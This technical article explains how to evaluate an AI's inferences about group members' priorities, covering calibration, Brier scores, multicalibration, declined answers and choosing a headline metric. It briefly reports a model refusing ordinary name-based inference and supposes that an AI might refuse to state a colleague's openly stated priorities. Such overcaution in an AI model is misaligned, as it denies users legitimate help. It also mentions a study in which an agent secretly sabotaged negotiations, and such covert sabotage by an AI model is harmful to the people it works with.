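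The 15-point difference (95% interval 10.9 to 19.1) arises because a reader who assumes that others share its priorities is right whenever they do. Most of it is a gain in accuracy when priorities are similar, since an uninvolved reader whose points the researchers did not change scored 53.8%. Wording mattered less, with accuracy at 52.5% when the researchers rewrote the negotiator's messages in an assertive tone and 47.2% in an accommodating one. All these figures come from one reader model and from pairs, so the effect in larger groups is unknown. The researchers recommend scoring cases where the reader's priorities align with the other person's separately from cases where they conflict. For an assistant that works for Ana, this means analyzing how far each participant's priorities are from Ana's, as well as from the group's.

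The restaurant chats that Lim and colleagues studied are the closest to a direct test, because GPT-5 had to infer each friend's views from a real group conversation. The published scores are broken down by group and type of information, but not by how much each friend wrote. GPT-5's optimism bias also extended to suggestions, which is another sign that mild speakers are easy to misread. In the five groups where it was worst at judging the strength of suggestions, it classed 46% of the weak ones as moderate.

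Data from the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues could fill part of the gap. It includes the discussions and private answers needed to test how the accuracy of an AI's inferences varies with how much each participant contributed and how far their views were from the group's. However, the chats are short, so they would mostly test how well an AI infers priorities from very little evidence.

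## Whether stated confidence is right for each participant

If the AI can't tell what Eli wants and reports low confidence in its guess, a facilitator can ask him. The AI's stated confidence has to be accurate for quiet participants, which accuracy on average doesn't guarantee.

Suppose a system predicts which of two issues matters more to a participant, always with 80% confidence. Two thirds of its predictions concern talkative people, and it gets 95% of those right. The other third concern quiet people, and it gets 50% of those right, which is no better than chance. Its overall accuracy is 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.50 = 0.80, which matches its stated confidence.

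### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes. Let pⱼ be the confidence in prediction j, let yⱼ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let N be the number of items. Then

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(pⱼ − yⱼ)²

Lower is better. At 80% confidence, a right answer costs 0.2² = 0.04 and a wrong one costs 0.8² = 0.64.

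| | Talkative | Quiet | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −0.15 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

A system that was right 80% of the time about everyone would also have a Brier score of 0.16, so the overall figures don't distinguish the two systems. For quiet people, the first system does worse than one that always states 50%, which would score 0.25.

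If a prediction has a true chance q of being right, its expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence p equals q, so a system cannot improve its score by exaggerating or hedging. The first term depends only on accuracy and accounts for about 0.20 of the 0.27 difference between quiet and talkative people here. Wrong confidence accounts for the other 0.07. A worse Brier score for quiet people therefore does not by itself show that the AI's confidence about them is wrong.

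Calibration error measures the confidence directly. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence, for example 50–60% and 60–70%, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

Calibration error = Σ (N_b/N) × |average confidence in bin b − accuracy in bin b|

The 80% system uses only one bin. Its calibration error is 0 overall, 0.15 for talkative people and 0.30 for quiet people.

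The Brier score also splits into parts, as *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) sets out. If p_b is the confidence stated in bin b, ȳ_b the accuracy there and ȳ the overall accuracy, then

Brier score = Σ(N_b/N)(p_b − ȳ_b)² − Σ(N_b/N)(ȳ_b − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The split is exact if all predictions in a bin have the same stated confidence. The first sum is a squared version of calibration error. The second is discrimination, which is large when high-confidence predictions are right much more often than low-confidence ones. Forecasters call the first sum reliability and the second resolution, and a lower reliability score is better. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecast's resolution is larger than its reliability score.

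The 80% system scores 0 − 0 + 0.16, with perfect calibration and no discrimination. If it stated 95% for talkative people and 50% for quiet ones, its discrimination would be 0.045 and its Brier score would fall to 0.115. When the 80% system's calibration is measured separately for each group, the same 0.045 is its average calibration error (2/3 × 0.15² + 1/3 × 0.30² = 0.045).

In *Mind or Message?*, the AI readers' stated confidence was close to their accuracy on average but barely differed between right and wrong answers. Over 2,560 judgments of a negotiator's top priority, confidence ranged only from 35% to 65%. It averaged 53.7% for right answers and 52.0% for wrong ones, so someone looking at one judgment could learn almost nothing from its confidence. These figures put average confidence at about 52.9%, compared with an average accuracy of 53.6% across the eight versions of the test.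 Confidence was too low, however, for readers whose own points matched the negotiator's. They were right 66.6% of the time, which is more than the highest confidence that any reader stated.

### Getting a confidence from a language model

The easiest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions in *ConfidenceBench*. The best two models had Brier scores of 0.103, while five did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four answers and stating 25% confidence. Developers have released stronger models since.

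Models tend to state the same few confidence values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 mostly gave values such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving the bin edges noticeably changed its calibration error. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), every main model overstated its confidence on a hard ten-choice test, most severely when its word probabilities showed that it was unsure. Models are likely to be unsure about quiet participants too. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), better prompts don't reliably fix overconfidence, but combining stated numbers with repeated sampling can help.

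Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times and using the share of runs that give an answer as the confidence in that answer. If 14 of 20 runs put Place above Cost for Eli, the confidence is 70%. This measures how consistent the model is, and a model can be consistently wrong. If System A gave the group's usual order for Eli on every run, its confidence would be 100%, even though Eli's order is the exact reverse.

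An evaluator with access to the model's word probabilities can also ask the model whether an answer is true and use the probability of "true" as its confidence. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes asking whether the information so far is *sufficient* to establish the answer as the only correct one. The paper compares the methods on guessing games in which clues arrive one at a time. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, across the stages of a city-guessing game.

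| Source of the confidence | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 65.5 | 67.0 |
| Agreement among samples | 56.9 | 68.9 |
| Probability that the answer is true | 80.0 | 57.6 |
| Probability that the clues are sufficient | 5.3 | 28.3 |

Both models date from 2024. The city game resembles inferring priorities because many answers fit the early clues. On trivia questions with a single answer from the start, agreement among samples was usually the best-calibrated measure of confidence.

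The same study tested whether confidence rises just because a conversation gets longer. After an exchange that contained no clue, Qwen's probability that its answer was true rose from 52% to 67%. Llama's probability that the clues were sufficient fell from 14% to 3% after such an exchange, but rose to 28% after a real clue. Asking about sufficiency was not always reliable, since Qwen's probability that the clues were sufficient fell even after real clues.

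A group transcript can keep growing while a quiet participant says nothing, and the extra text shouldn't make the AI more confident about that person's priorities. An evaluator can test this by inserting ten lines about room bookings between Ana and Ben and checking that the AI's confidence about Eli, who says nothing in them, doesn't rise.

A system can also give a probability for every possible priority order. The probability that Eli ranks Place above Cost is then the sum of the probabilities of all orders that put Place above Cost. This keeps the answers consistent. A model asked about one pair at a time may give 80% for Cost over Date, 80% for Date over Place and 80% for Place over Cost. These add up to 240%, but at most two of the three can be true at once, so the total cannot exceed 200%. The drawback of using full orders is their number, which is already 120 for five issues.

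### Beliefs over six orders in the campsite negotiations

The CaSiNo campsite negotiations are convenient for testing such beliefs because their three issues can be ranked in only six orders. Besides ranking accuracy, discussed earlier, Cui and Lin scored the probabilities that their systems gave to each order. In their "teacher", a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters rates how well the dialogue so far fits each order, and a separate calculation turns the ratings into probabilities. The "student", a model of the same size, was trained to output the teacher's probabilities together with its next move. For comparison, they prompted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model five times at each turn and used the share of answers naming each order as that order's probability.

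For probabilities over K orders, the Brier score adds up the squared errors on all of them. Cui and Lin then divide by K, which is six here:

Brier score = (1/K) × Σ(p(order) − y(order))²

The outcome y is 1 for the true order and 0 for the others. A uniform guess gives each of the six orders a probability of 1/6, so its score is [(5/6)² + 5 × (1/6)²]/6 = 5/36, or 0.139.

| Source of the probabilities | Brier score | Relative to a uniform guess |
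|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.085 | 0.61 |
| Student | 0.114 | 0.82 |
| Keyword rules | 0.134 | 0.96 |
| Uniform guess | 0.139 | 1 |
| Prompted 70B model | 0.194 | 1.40 |
| Certain and always wrong | 0.333 | 2.40 |

The reason for the division is that with two options it gives exactly the score for a single event. But it also shrinks the scale, making the worst possible score 0.333. A reader who knows that always stating 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.25 could easily mistake the student's 0.114 for a very good result, when it is only 18% better than a uniform guess. With four issues and 24 orders, a uniform guess would score 0.040, so scores for different numbers of issues are comparable only after dividing by the score of a uniform guess, as in the last column.

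The 70B model is at some disadvantage because five answers can only produce probabilities in steps of 20%. If the answers are independent, this adds at most 0.028 to its score, so its underlying probabilities would still score at least 0.166, worse than a uniform guess.

The student's mean confidence was 0.725, but its most probable order was right only 51.8% of the time, so it was overconfident by about 21 percentage points. The Brier score doesn't support Cui and Lin's claim that the student's beliefs are well calibrated, because a system that finds the right order three times as often as chance can beat a uniform guess on that score even if it is badly overconfident. Models with very different accuracy can also get the same Brier score. In another of their comparisons, a model trained directly on the true orders picked the right one 45.3% of the time, and one asked for probabilities without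 that training did so 12.6% of the time, yet both scored 0.163.

At the first turn, the student scored 0.146, slightly worse than a uniform guess. It already rated some priority orders as more likely than others, with almost no evidence from the dialogue. In a group meeting, the AI may have that little evidence about a silent member throughout.

The test covered 150 dialogues and 1,054 turns, with about seven predictions per dialogue. It inferred the priorities of only one of the two negotiators in each dialogue, always from the same side, so the results do not show whether confidence was equally accurate for both. They also do not separate negotiators who said a lot from those who said little.

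It is also unclear how much the student's stated beliefs affect what it does. When Cui and Lin replaced its probabilities with certainty about the true order of priorities, its next move changed on 1.5% of turns. When they used certainty about a badly wrong order instead, its move changed on 1.8% of turns. An evaluator who wants a facilitator to ask people about their priorities when its confidence is low should check that it does.

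### Too few items for one person's calibration

Suppose both systems state 70% confidence for each of the committee's 30 pairs, and each gets 21 right. Both look perfectly calibrated overall, but for Eli, System A's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 70 points and System B's by 3. However, System A's six errors for Eli all come from one reversed ranking in one meeting, which is too little evidence to establish how well calibrated it is for him in general.

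Having more items per person helps less than one might hope, because calibration error takes the absolute value of each bin's gap. Chance deviations in either direction therefore count as error, and *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the result is positive even for a perfectly calibrated system. The table gives the average calibration error for such a system when the items are independent.

| Items | All stated at 80% | Spread evenly over 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95% |
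|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With ten items in five bins, a perfectly calibrated system appears to be off by 23 points. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that this bias fades only when items far outnumber bins. When items come from the transcript, quiet people usually have fewer of them, so the AI's calibration error will look worse for them even if its confidence is equally well calibrated for everyone.

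The bias is smaller when the true error is large. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a model's average calibration error was 0.263 on samples of 50 items and 0.240 on samples of 500. Results varied much more across the small samples, with a standard deviation of 0.038 compared with 0.008 for the large ones.

A workable substitute is the signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. It is reported by ffrench-Constant and colleagues beside the Brier score. A positive gap means the AI is overconfident. The gap is calculated without bins or absolute values, so chance errors cancel when the evaluator averages it over people. For one person with ten items and 80% accuracy, its standard error is still about 13 percentage points, so it too needs data from many conversations.

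The evaluator can therefore group participants into the airtime bands used earlier and average the gap for each person, then across the people in each band. With 100 quiet participants from separate meetings, ten independent items each and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points, which is easily small enough to detect the 30-point gap in the 80% example. When several participants come from the same meeting, the evaluator can resample whole conversations to get a confidence interval.

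Within an airtime band, overconfidence about some people can cancel underconfidence about others. A system that gives the usual order whenever evidence is thin will be underconfident about quiet people who agree with the group and overconfident about quiet people who dissent. If there is enough data, evaluators should split each airtime band by distance from the usual order. It is also worth splitting by the number of preference statements, partly because one comparison can then be made without knowing the true answers. If average confidence is the same for people who made ten preference statements as for people who made none, the system isn't adjusting its confidence to the evidence.

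### Multicalibration

A system that is calibrated for both quiet people and dissenters may still be miscalibrated for people who joined late or wrote in another language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found systematic differences in calibration between English and other languages across more than 100 languages. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. In its ideal form, 80% of the inferences about quiet people that the AI states with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds for every other group and confidence level.

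In practice the requirement has a tolerance. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, use this form for each group g:

Average squared calibration error in g ≤ α / (share of items in g)

The evaluator chooses α, and the resulting error limit is looser for small groups, which matters for anyone who is both quiet and dissenting. With α = 0.001, the limit corresponds to an error of about 3 percentage points for the whole dataset and about 16 points for a group with 4% of the items. A claim that a system is multicalibrated therefore means little without the value of α and the sizes of the groups.

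A common algorithm repeatedly finds the group and confidence level that contribute most to the error, and replaces the stated confidence there with the observed accuracy. In the 80% example, it would first change the confidence for quiet people to 50%, which lowers the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.13. It would then raise the confidence for talkative people to 95%, which lowers the score to 0.115. The system would still be right about quiet people only half the time, but a facilitator who saw the 50% confidence would know to ask them.

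Fedorova and colleagues found a real case that closely matches the 80% example. They estimated how likely each answer from a small language model, Qwen3-8B, was to be right, and calibrated the estimates by topic. Among computer security answers with confidences of 70 to 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the rest. The percentages imply that these two groups contained just 34 and 53 answers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Across four question-answering datasets, grouping answers by reasoning as well as topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5 to 15.0% compared with grouping by topic alone. An evaluator of group conversations could similarly group predictions by whether the AI's reasoning cites anything the participant said.

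The correction can use only groups that are identifiable when the AI makes its prediction. Airtime and preference statements are visible in the transcript, but dissent isn't, because the evaluator measures it from the private rankings that the AI is trying to infer. The evaluator can check calibration for dissenting participants afterwards, but can correct it only by using something visible, such as how often a person objects to proposals.

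*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects the confidence of language models that compare pairs of answers. Its method searches the model's internal representation of the text, so not every group has to be named. The paper also finds that supplying known groups directly can reduce the remaining error for those groups, which is a reason to supply airtime bands explicitly.

All these methods need labelled data, here private rankings from conversations like those the AI will encounter. With little data, they can fit noise in small groups and make the stated confidence less accurate. But they work at scale. *MCGrad* (2025) reports that its method reduced calibration error for 86% of more than 120 models on a company's internal platform.

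### "I don't know" answers

Leaving refusals out of the macro average makes a system look better than it is, and the same is true of the Brier score. Suppose the 80% system starts to decline items about quiet people at random. This lowers its coverage, the share of items it answers.

| Items about quiet people that it answers | Coverage | Accuracy when it answers | Brier score when it answers | Correct answers as a share of all items |
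|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 80% |
| Half | 83% | 86% | 0.124 | 72% |
| None | 67% | 95% | 0.07 | 63% |

The system's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% even though it has learned nothing new about anyone. The last column has the opposite fault because it counts a justified refusal as an error.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace each refusal with a random answer at the confidence of a guess. For a pair of issues, this means the half credit for accuracy used earlier and a Brier score of 0.25. Accuracy is then 80% in all three rows, and the Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.145 and 0.13. That improvement is deserved, because 50% is the right confidence for these predictions. For a distribution over orders, a refusal should get the score of a uniform guess.

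Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) show in *Who Gets Counted?* how much more accurate a language model can look when it answers selectively. They had several tools infer the race of nearly 18,000 North Carolina voters from their names and compared the answers with what the voters had reported. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, was right 89.3% of the time when it answered, the highest figure of any tool, but it answered for only 50.5% of voters. A conventional classifier, pyethnicity, answered for everyone and was right 78.5% of the time. When the researchers kept only pyethnicity's most confident answers, as many as Haiku had given, its accuracy rose to 94.1%.

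Haiku also answered unevenly across groups, giving no usable answer for 75.0% of Black voters and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. When it did answer for Black voters, it was right 67.2% of the time. It therefore correctly identified only 16.8% of all Black voters, which neither coverage nor accuracy would show alone.

Evaluators should report how often the AI answers and how accurate those answers are, either for each participant or for each band of participants with similar airtime. When comparing two systems, they should match coverage (the share of items the AI answers) within each band. If they match only overall coverage, one system could skip the quiet people while the other skips difficult items about everyone.

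Letting the AI answer only when it is confident does not reliably protect the people it misreads. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this rule on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Average accuracy rose on all five, but the group with the lowest accuracy usually gained less than the others. On one language task, answering only the half of the items on which the model was most confident raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell because the model was most confident in its wrong answers.

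A system that relies on the group's usual order could fail in the same way. It would be highly confident about quiet dissenters like Eli, so the rule would keep its wrong answers about them. Jones and colleagues found that declining uncertain items improved accuracy for each group when they used models trained to be about equally accurate for every group before any refusals.

The evaluator should also record why the AI declined. Pipal and colleagues found that Haiku answered for 53.8% of voters when given their full names, but for only 31.1% when also given their county, although the county makes the answer easier to infer. They suggest that adding the county made the request look more like a query about an identifiable person. One wording of the request led to refusals for 99% of names. An AI asked about a named colleague's private priorities might decline for the same reason, even if the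 colleague had stated them plainly in the meeting.

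## Choosing the headline figure for the use at hand

An evaluation like the committee's produces several defensible scores for each system, but most readers will remember only one. The best headline figure is the score that drops when the system makes the most harmful mistakes, and which mistakes those are depends on how the inferences will be used.

### When everyone has to agree

Suppose a facilitator drafts a plan that goes ahead only if every member consents. One misread person can sink it, so the headline should be how often the system reads everybody correctly:

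All-participants-correct rate = conversations with no misread participant / all conversations

If a system reads each of six people correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it reads the whole group correctly in 0.9⁶ = 53% of conversations. But errors within a conversation are rarely independent. With the same 90% average, the whole-group rate could range from 40%, if no conversation contained more than one error, to 90%, if the system misread all six people in a tenth of conversations and nobody in the rest. The evaluator therefore has to count the conversations in which the system read everyone correctly, rather than calculate the rate from the average.

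"Correctly" also needs a definition. If it means getting the whole priority order right, or just the first priority, both systems fail on the committee. If it means putting at least four of the six pairs of priorities in the right order, System B succeeds and System A fails because of Eli. The standard should depend on the plan. For example, if members will refuse any plan that neglects their first priority, the system has to get first priorities right.

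*On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) points out that all-or-nothing scores punish one mistake as severely as a mistake on everything. A system that misreads only Eli gets the same zero as one that misreads all five members. Reporting how many people the system misread in each conversation distinguishes these cases. *ProMediate* (2025), which tests AI mediators in simulated negotiations, calls a unanimous yes-or-no definition of consensus too restrictive and tracks degrees of agreement instead. That makes sense when partial agreement is worth something, but the strict score is accurate when a single refusal stops the plan.

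The choice of headline figure can change what a system should predict. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) explains that choosing the likeliest answer to each question separately gives the lowest average error, while choosing the likeliest combination of answers gives the best all-or-nothing score. Suppose a transcript suggests a 70% chance that exactly one of Dana and Eli puts Date first, with each equally likely to be the one, and a 30% chance that both put Cost first. Predicting Cost for both has an average accuracy of 65% but is right about both only 30% of the time. Predicting Cost for Dana and Date for Eli is right about both 35% of the time, but its average accuracy is only 50%.

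Many decision rules need less than unanimity. In the sports-park negotiation that Konishi and colleagues studied, a deal needs the company, the Department of Tourism and at least three of the other four parties. Suppose the company's agent reads each of the five other parties correctly 90% of the time, independently, and a misread party always refuses. The agent would get everyone's consent 59% of the time, but it would meet the rule more often:

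0.9 × (0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1) = 0.85

The rule also determines how much each error matters. Reading Tourism correctly determines whether there is a deal 95% of the time. For the labour union the figure is 22%, because a deal can usually go through despite one refusal. An evaluator could use these figures as weights, so that an error about Tourism would count more than four times as much as one about the union.

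### When the total benefit counts

If a group wants the greatest total benefit, errors should count by what they cost. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) makes this point about medical decisions: expected regret depends on how much welfare each error costs as well as on how often errors occur. For a group conversation,

Expected loss = Σ (chance of misreading participant i) × (cost of misreading participant i)

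The evaluator can express these costs as stakes weights wᵢ that add up to 1. Compared with System B, System A gets one more pair right for each of Ana, Ben, Chen and Dana, and four fewer for Eli. The difference in their weighted pairwise accuracy is therefore

System A − System B = (1 − 5 × w_Eli)/6

System A is ahead if Eli has less than a fifth of the stakes, and System B is ahead if he has more.

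Somebody has to set those weights. If the members state their own stakes, each has a reason to exaggerate them. If the organizer sets the weights, they may give more weight to the member who pays for the event than to the one who has to give up a weekend. Giving everyone 100 points to spread over the issues removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake.

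*Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) argues that merging several people's loss functions into one metric is itself a group decision. If all the loss functions rank the predictions the same way, the choice among them doesn't matter. An evaluator can therefore publish the point at which the ranking changes, here when Eli has a fifth of the stakes, and let readers judge whether his share is above or below it.

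Even good weights can penalize errors that don't affect the decision. Scoring the decision itself avoids this. Suppose the committee has time to protect only two of the four issues. Each member gets 4 points if the plan protects their first priority, 3 for their second, 2 for their third and 1 for their last. A planner chooses the two issues with the highest predicted totals, and the table shows how many points the members actually get.

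| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chen | Dana | Eli | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and Date, from System A's predictions | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 30 |
| Cost and Topic, from System B's predictions | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 25 |

System A's plan has a higher total than any other pair of issues, even though System A reversed Eli's order. The group's usual order is enough to find the two issues with the most support. System B told the members apart but overestimated how many of them cared about Topic. Its plan has a lower total, but the worst-off member gets 4 points, compared with 3 under System A's plan. Adding up points also assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone, so the problem of setting stakes remains.

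### Records and fair hearings

Airtime weights suit a record of what people said, because the weighted score shows how much of the record a reader can trust. Weighting by statement also works, but the evaluator should count each distinct claim once so that repetition doesn't add weight. If Ana says ten times that the room must be cheap, the minutes will probably mention it once. If the minutes also include a line on what each member wants, that part needs equal weights, like any summary written once for everyone.

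In a public consultation or a mediation, the organizers owe each person a fair hearing, so equal weights and a floor are a better fit. The floor is a minimum score that a system must reach for every participant. Among the systems that reach it, the one with the highest macro average ranks first.

A rule that only maximizes the lowest score can sacrifice the many to protect one person, which is the usual objection to such protection. A floor limits the sacrifice because it requires nothing more once everyone has reached it. How much the others lose depends on the floor's height. In the earlier example, one system's only errors are on three of Eli's six pairs, while the other gets four of six right for everybody. With a floor of three correct pairs, both systems qualify and the first wins on its average. A floor of four excludes the first. A floor of three is a very low standard, since random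 guessing averages three correct pairs.

Each headline therefore expresses a view about whose errors matter.

| Use | Headline | Whose errors count most | Ahead on the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan that needs everyone's consent | All-participants-correct rate | Anyone's, and one error is as bad as five | System B, if four of six pairs counts as correct |
| Greatest total benefit | Stakes-weighted accuracy, or the value of the resulting plan | Those about people with the most to lose | System A, if Eli has under a fifth of the stakes |
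| A record of what people said | Airtime-weighted accuracy | Those about people who said the most | System A |
| A fair hearing for each person | Macro average with a floor | Everyone's equally, unless someone falls below the floor | System B, with a floor of four pairs |

### Does better inference lead to better outcomes?

These arguments depend on the assumption that inferring people's priorities correctly leads to better outcomes. Konishi and colleagues' experiment allows a partial test, because they ran 500 negotiations with each method of estimating the other parties' preferences. The table shows how often the final deal was acceptable to all six parties, and how often it met the less demanding rule for a deal.

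| Method | Who made estimates | Acceptable to all six | Met the deal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimates | Nobody | 37% | 76% |
| Combined | Company only | 46% | 78% |
| Combined | All six | 62% | 89% |
| Offers only | Company only | 45% | 82% |
| Offers only | All six | 56% | 92% |
| Direct | Company only | 40% | 75% |
| Direct | All six | 32% | 69% |

Full agreement rose from 37% to 62% when all six agents used the combined method, but was 32% when all six used GPT-4.1's direct estimates, even though the two methods had almost the same average error. Konishi and colleagues suggest that the combined method helped agents propose deals that suited everyone because its accuracy was more even across parties.

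The offers-only results are hard to reconcile with that explanation. The method's errors were the largest and most uneven, yet it reached 56% full agreement and met the deal rule more often than any other method. The standard error of the difference between two methods' full-agreement rates is about 3 points, so the combined method's 6-point lead over the offers-only method could be partly luck, but its 30-point lead over direct estimates is too large for luck to explain.

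The published errors also cover only the company's estimates. When only the company made estimates, the combined method led the direct one by 6 points. The gap widened to 30 points when the other five agents made estimates too, but the study does not report how accurate those agents' estimates were. They may have been much worse with the direct method.

Stability is another possible explanation. The combined and offers-only methods both update a fixed set of hypotheses after each round, so earlier evidence keeps its influence. Direct estimates may have jumped from round to round, leading agents to change course. The study does not report this either.

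Squared error may also be the wrong measure, because adding the same number of points to every option on an issue raises the error without changing the ranking of deals. Only 21 of the 720 possible deals meet the rule, and only three suit all six parties, so small errors about those few deals can matter more than large ones elsewhere. With all six agents making estimates, an acceptable deal came up at some point in 98% of negotiations under the combined method and 93% under the direct one. The final deal was acceptable in only 89% and 69%, respectively, so most of the difference between the methods came from choosing the final deal rather than finding an acceptable one.

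An experimenter could test the balance explanation by giving the agents the parties' true points with added noise. The experimenter would keep the total noise the same but spread it evenly across parties in some negotiations and concentrate it on one party in others. If balance matters, evenly spread noise should produce more agreements than concentrated noise.

Another study gives more reason to doubt that better inference is enough. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a small language model (4 billion parameters) to negotiate. Versions of the model that predicted the other side's next action more accurately tended to get better results, but accuracy at inferring the other side's preferences was hardly related to results. The untrained model already inferred preferences correctly 62% of the time, and the trained versions reached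 only 63 to 71%. With so little variation, even a real effect would be hard to detect. The games also had only two parties, and the results measured what the model won for itself, not what a group gained.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a buyer agent and a seller agent negotiated ten terms of a car purchase. In some conditions, one or both received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. Utility is 0 for a deal no better than walking away and 1 for an ideal deal.

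| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Sum | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer. The seller's utility showed no sign of a gain, and its small fall could be due to chance. The informed agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the information, since by the middle of a negotiation about 70% of their beliefs about the other side's priorities were right. But they often conceded what the other side wanted without getting much in return. Requiring each agent to state what it would give and what it wanted back did not make the deals more efficient.

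The results are more encouraging, though, for an AI that serves a whole group. In a second experiment, deals between two informed agents were closer to the point where neither side could gain without the other losing (an average distance of 0.053, against 0.084 for uninformed agents), so the information reduced waste even if its holder didn't profit from it. *Mind or Message?* gives weaker evidence in the same direction. The half of pairs that modelled each other more accurately captured the benefit of a shared interest in 26.7% of deals, compared with 18.8% for the less accurate half. The more accurate pairs still lost 20.0% of the available value overall, against 21.3% for the others. The study did not manipulate accuracy, so something else may explain the difference.

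The form of the information can also matter. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 AI agents haggle over prices with a simulated opponent. In some runs, the agent received exact probabilities for the opponent's hidden characteristics. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1% of the gap to a near-optimal strategy, while revealing the true characteristics closed all of it. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about its opponents but came ninth in the value it obtained. Newer agents may make better use of uncertain information.

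Instructions can also help agents act on what they infer about others. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated repeatedly while one of them secretly tried to prevent any deal. The others identified the saboteur within a few games, but they reliably reached more agreements only when their instructions explained how to use that knowledge. The largest gain was 23 percentage points.

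Scoring outcomes alone is no substitute for scoring inferences. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) describes a small model that made 145 correct choices but held at least one wrong belief each time. A larger model chose wrongly in 26 cases where all its beliefs were right. *DialToM* (2026) also found that all 14 models it tested had a gap between how well they inferred people's mental states from a dialogue and how well they forecast what those states would lead to.

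An evaluator can test whether more accurate inferences would improve a particular facilitator's outcomes by running it on the same conversations three times, once with its own inferences, once with the true priorities, and once with the group's usual priority order applied to everyone. If the true priorities don't improve the outcome, more accurate inferences probably won't either. If the usual order works as well as the true priorities, knowing individuals' priorities adds nothing for that use.

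### A report for Systems A and B

A short report can put the headline figure first and the others below it. For the committee, using pairwise accuracy, the figures would be as follows.

| Figure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Macro average | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lowest participant score | 0 | 0.667 |
| Airtime-weighted score | 0.858 | 0.733 |
| Gain over the majority-order baseline | 0 | 0 |
| At least four of six pairs right for everyone | No | Yes |
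| Coverage, by airtime band | | |
| Confidence minus accuracy, by airtime band | | |
| 95% interval for each figure | | |

The last three rows are blank because the systems had no option to decline and because one meeting is too little data to test calibration or calculate an interval. The two zeros for gain need a note that System B found seven of the nine departures from the usual order and System A found none.

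The evaluator should choose and define the headline figure before seeing any results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) proposes a two-phase protocol in which researchers record their goals and problem definition before training or validating any model. Readers can then compare the published results with the plan and notice what is missing. For group conversations, the plan should also settle the details below, because each figure can improve even if the system's inferences do not.

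| Figure | Fix beforehand | How to raise it without better inferences |
|---|---|---|
| All-participants-correct rate | What counts as correct, and the mix of group sizes | Test smaller groups |
| Macro average | Who counts as a participant, and the credit for refusals | Leave out people who barely spoke |
| Lowest score or floor | The floor, the minimum number of items and the correction for luck | Exclude the worst-served people for having too few items |
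| Airtime-weighted score | Words or seconds, and whether the AI's own words count | Give everyone the priorities of whoever talks most |
| Stakes-weighted score | The weights and who sets them | Choose weights after seeing which people the system misread |
| Gain over the baseline | How to find the usual order | Calculate the usual order without the person it will be compared with, which weakens the baseline |
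| Coverage | How the system may decline | Guess whenever evidence is missing |
| Calibration by airtime band | The edges of the bands | State the band's average accuracy as the confidence in every prediction |

Readers can spot some of these tricks in another row. Guessing raises coverage but lowers accuracy, and copying the most talkative person gives no gain over the baseline when that person has the usual order, as Ana does. Leaving people out is harder to spot because it can improve several figures at once, so the report should also state how many people took part and how many the evaluator scored. If the plan has to change after the results are in, for example because the transcripts had the wrong speaker labels, the evaluator should publish the figures under both the old and new definitions.
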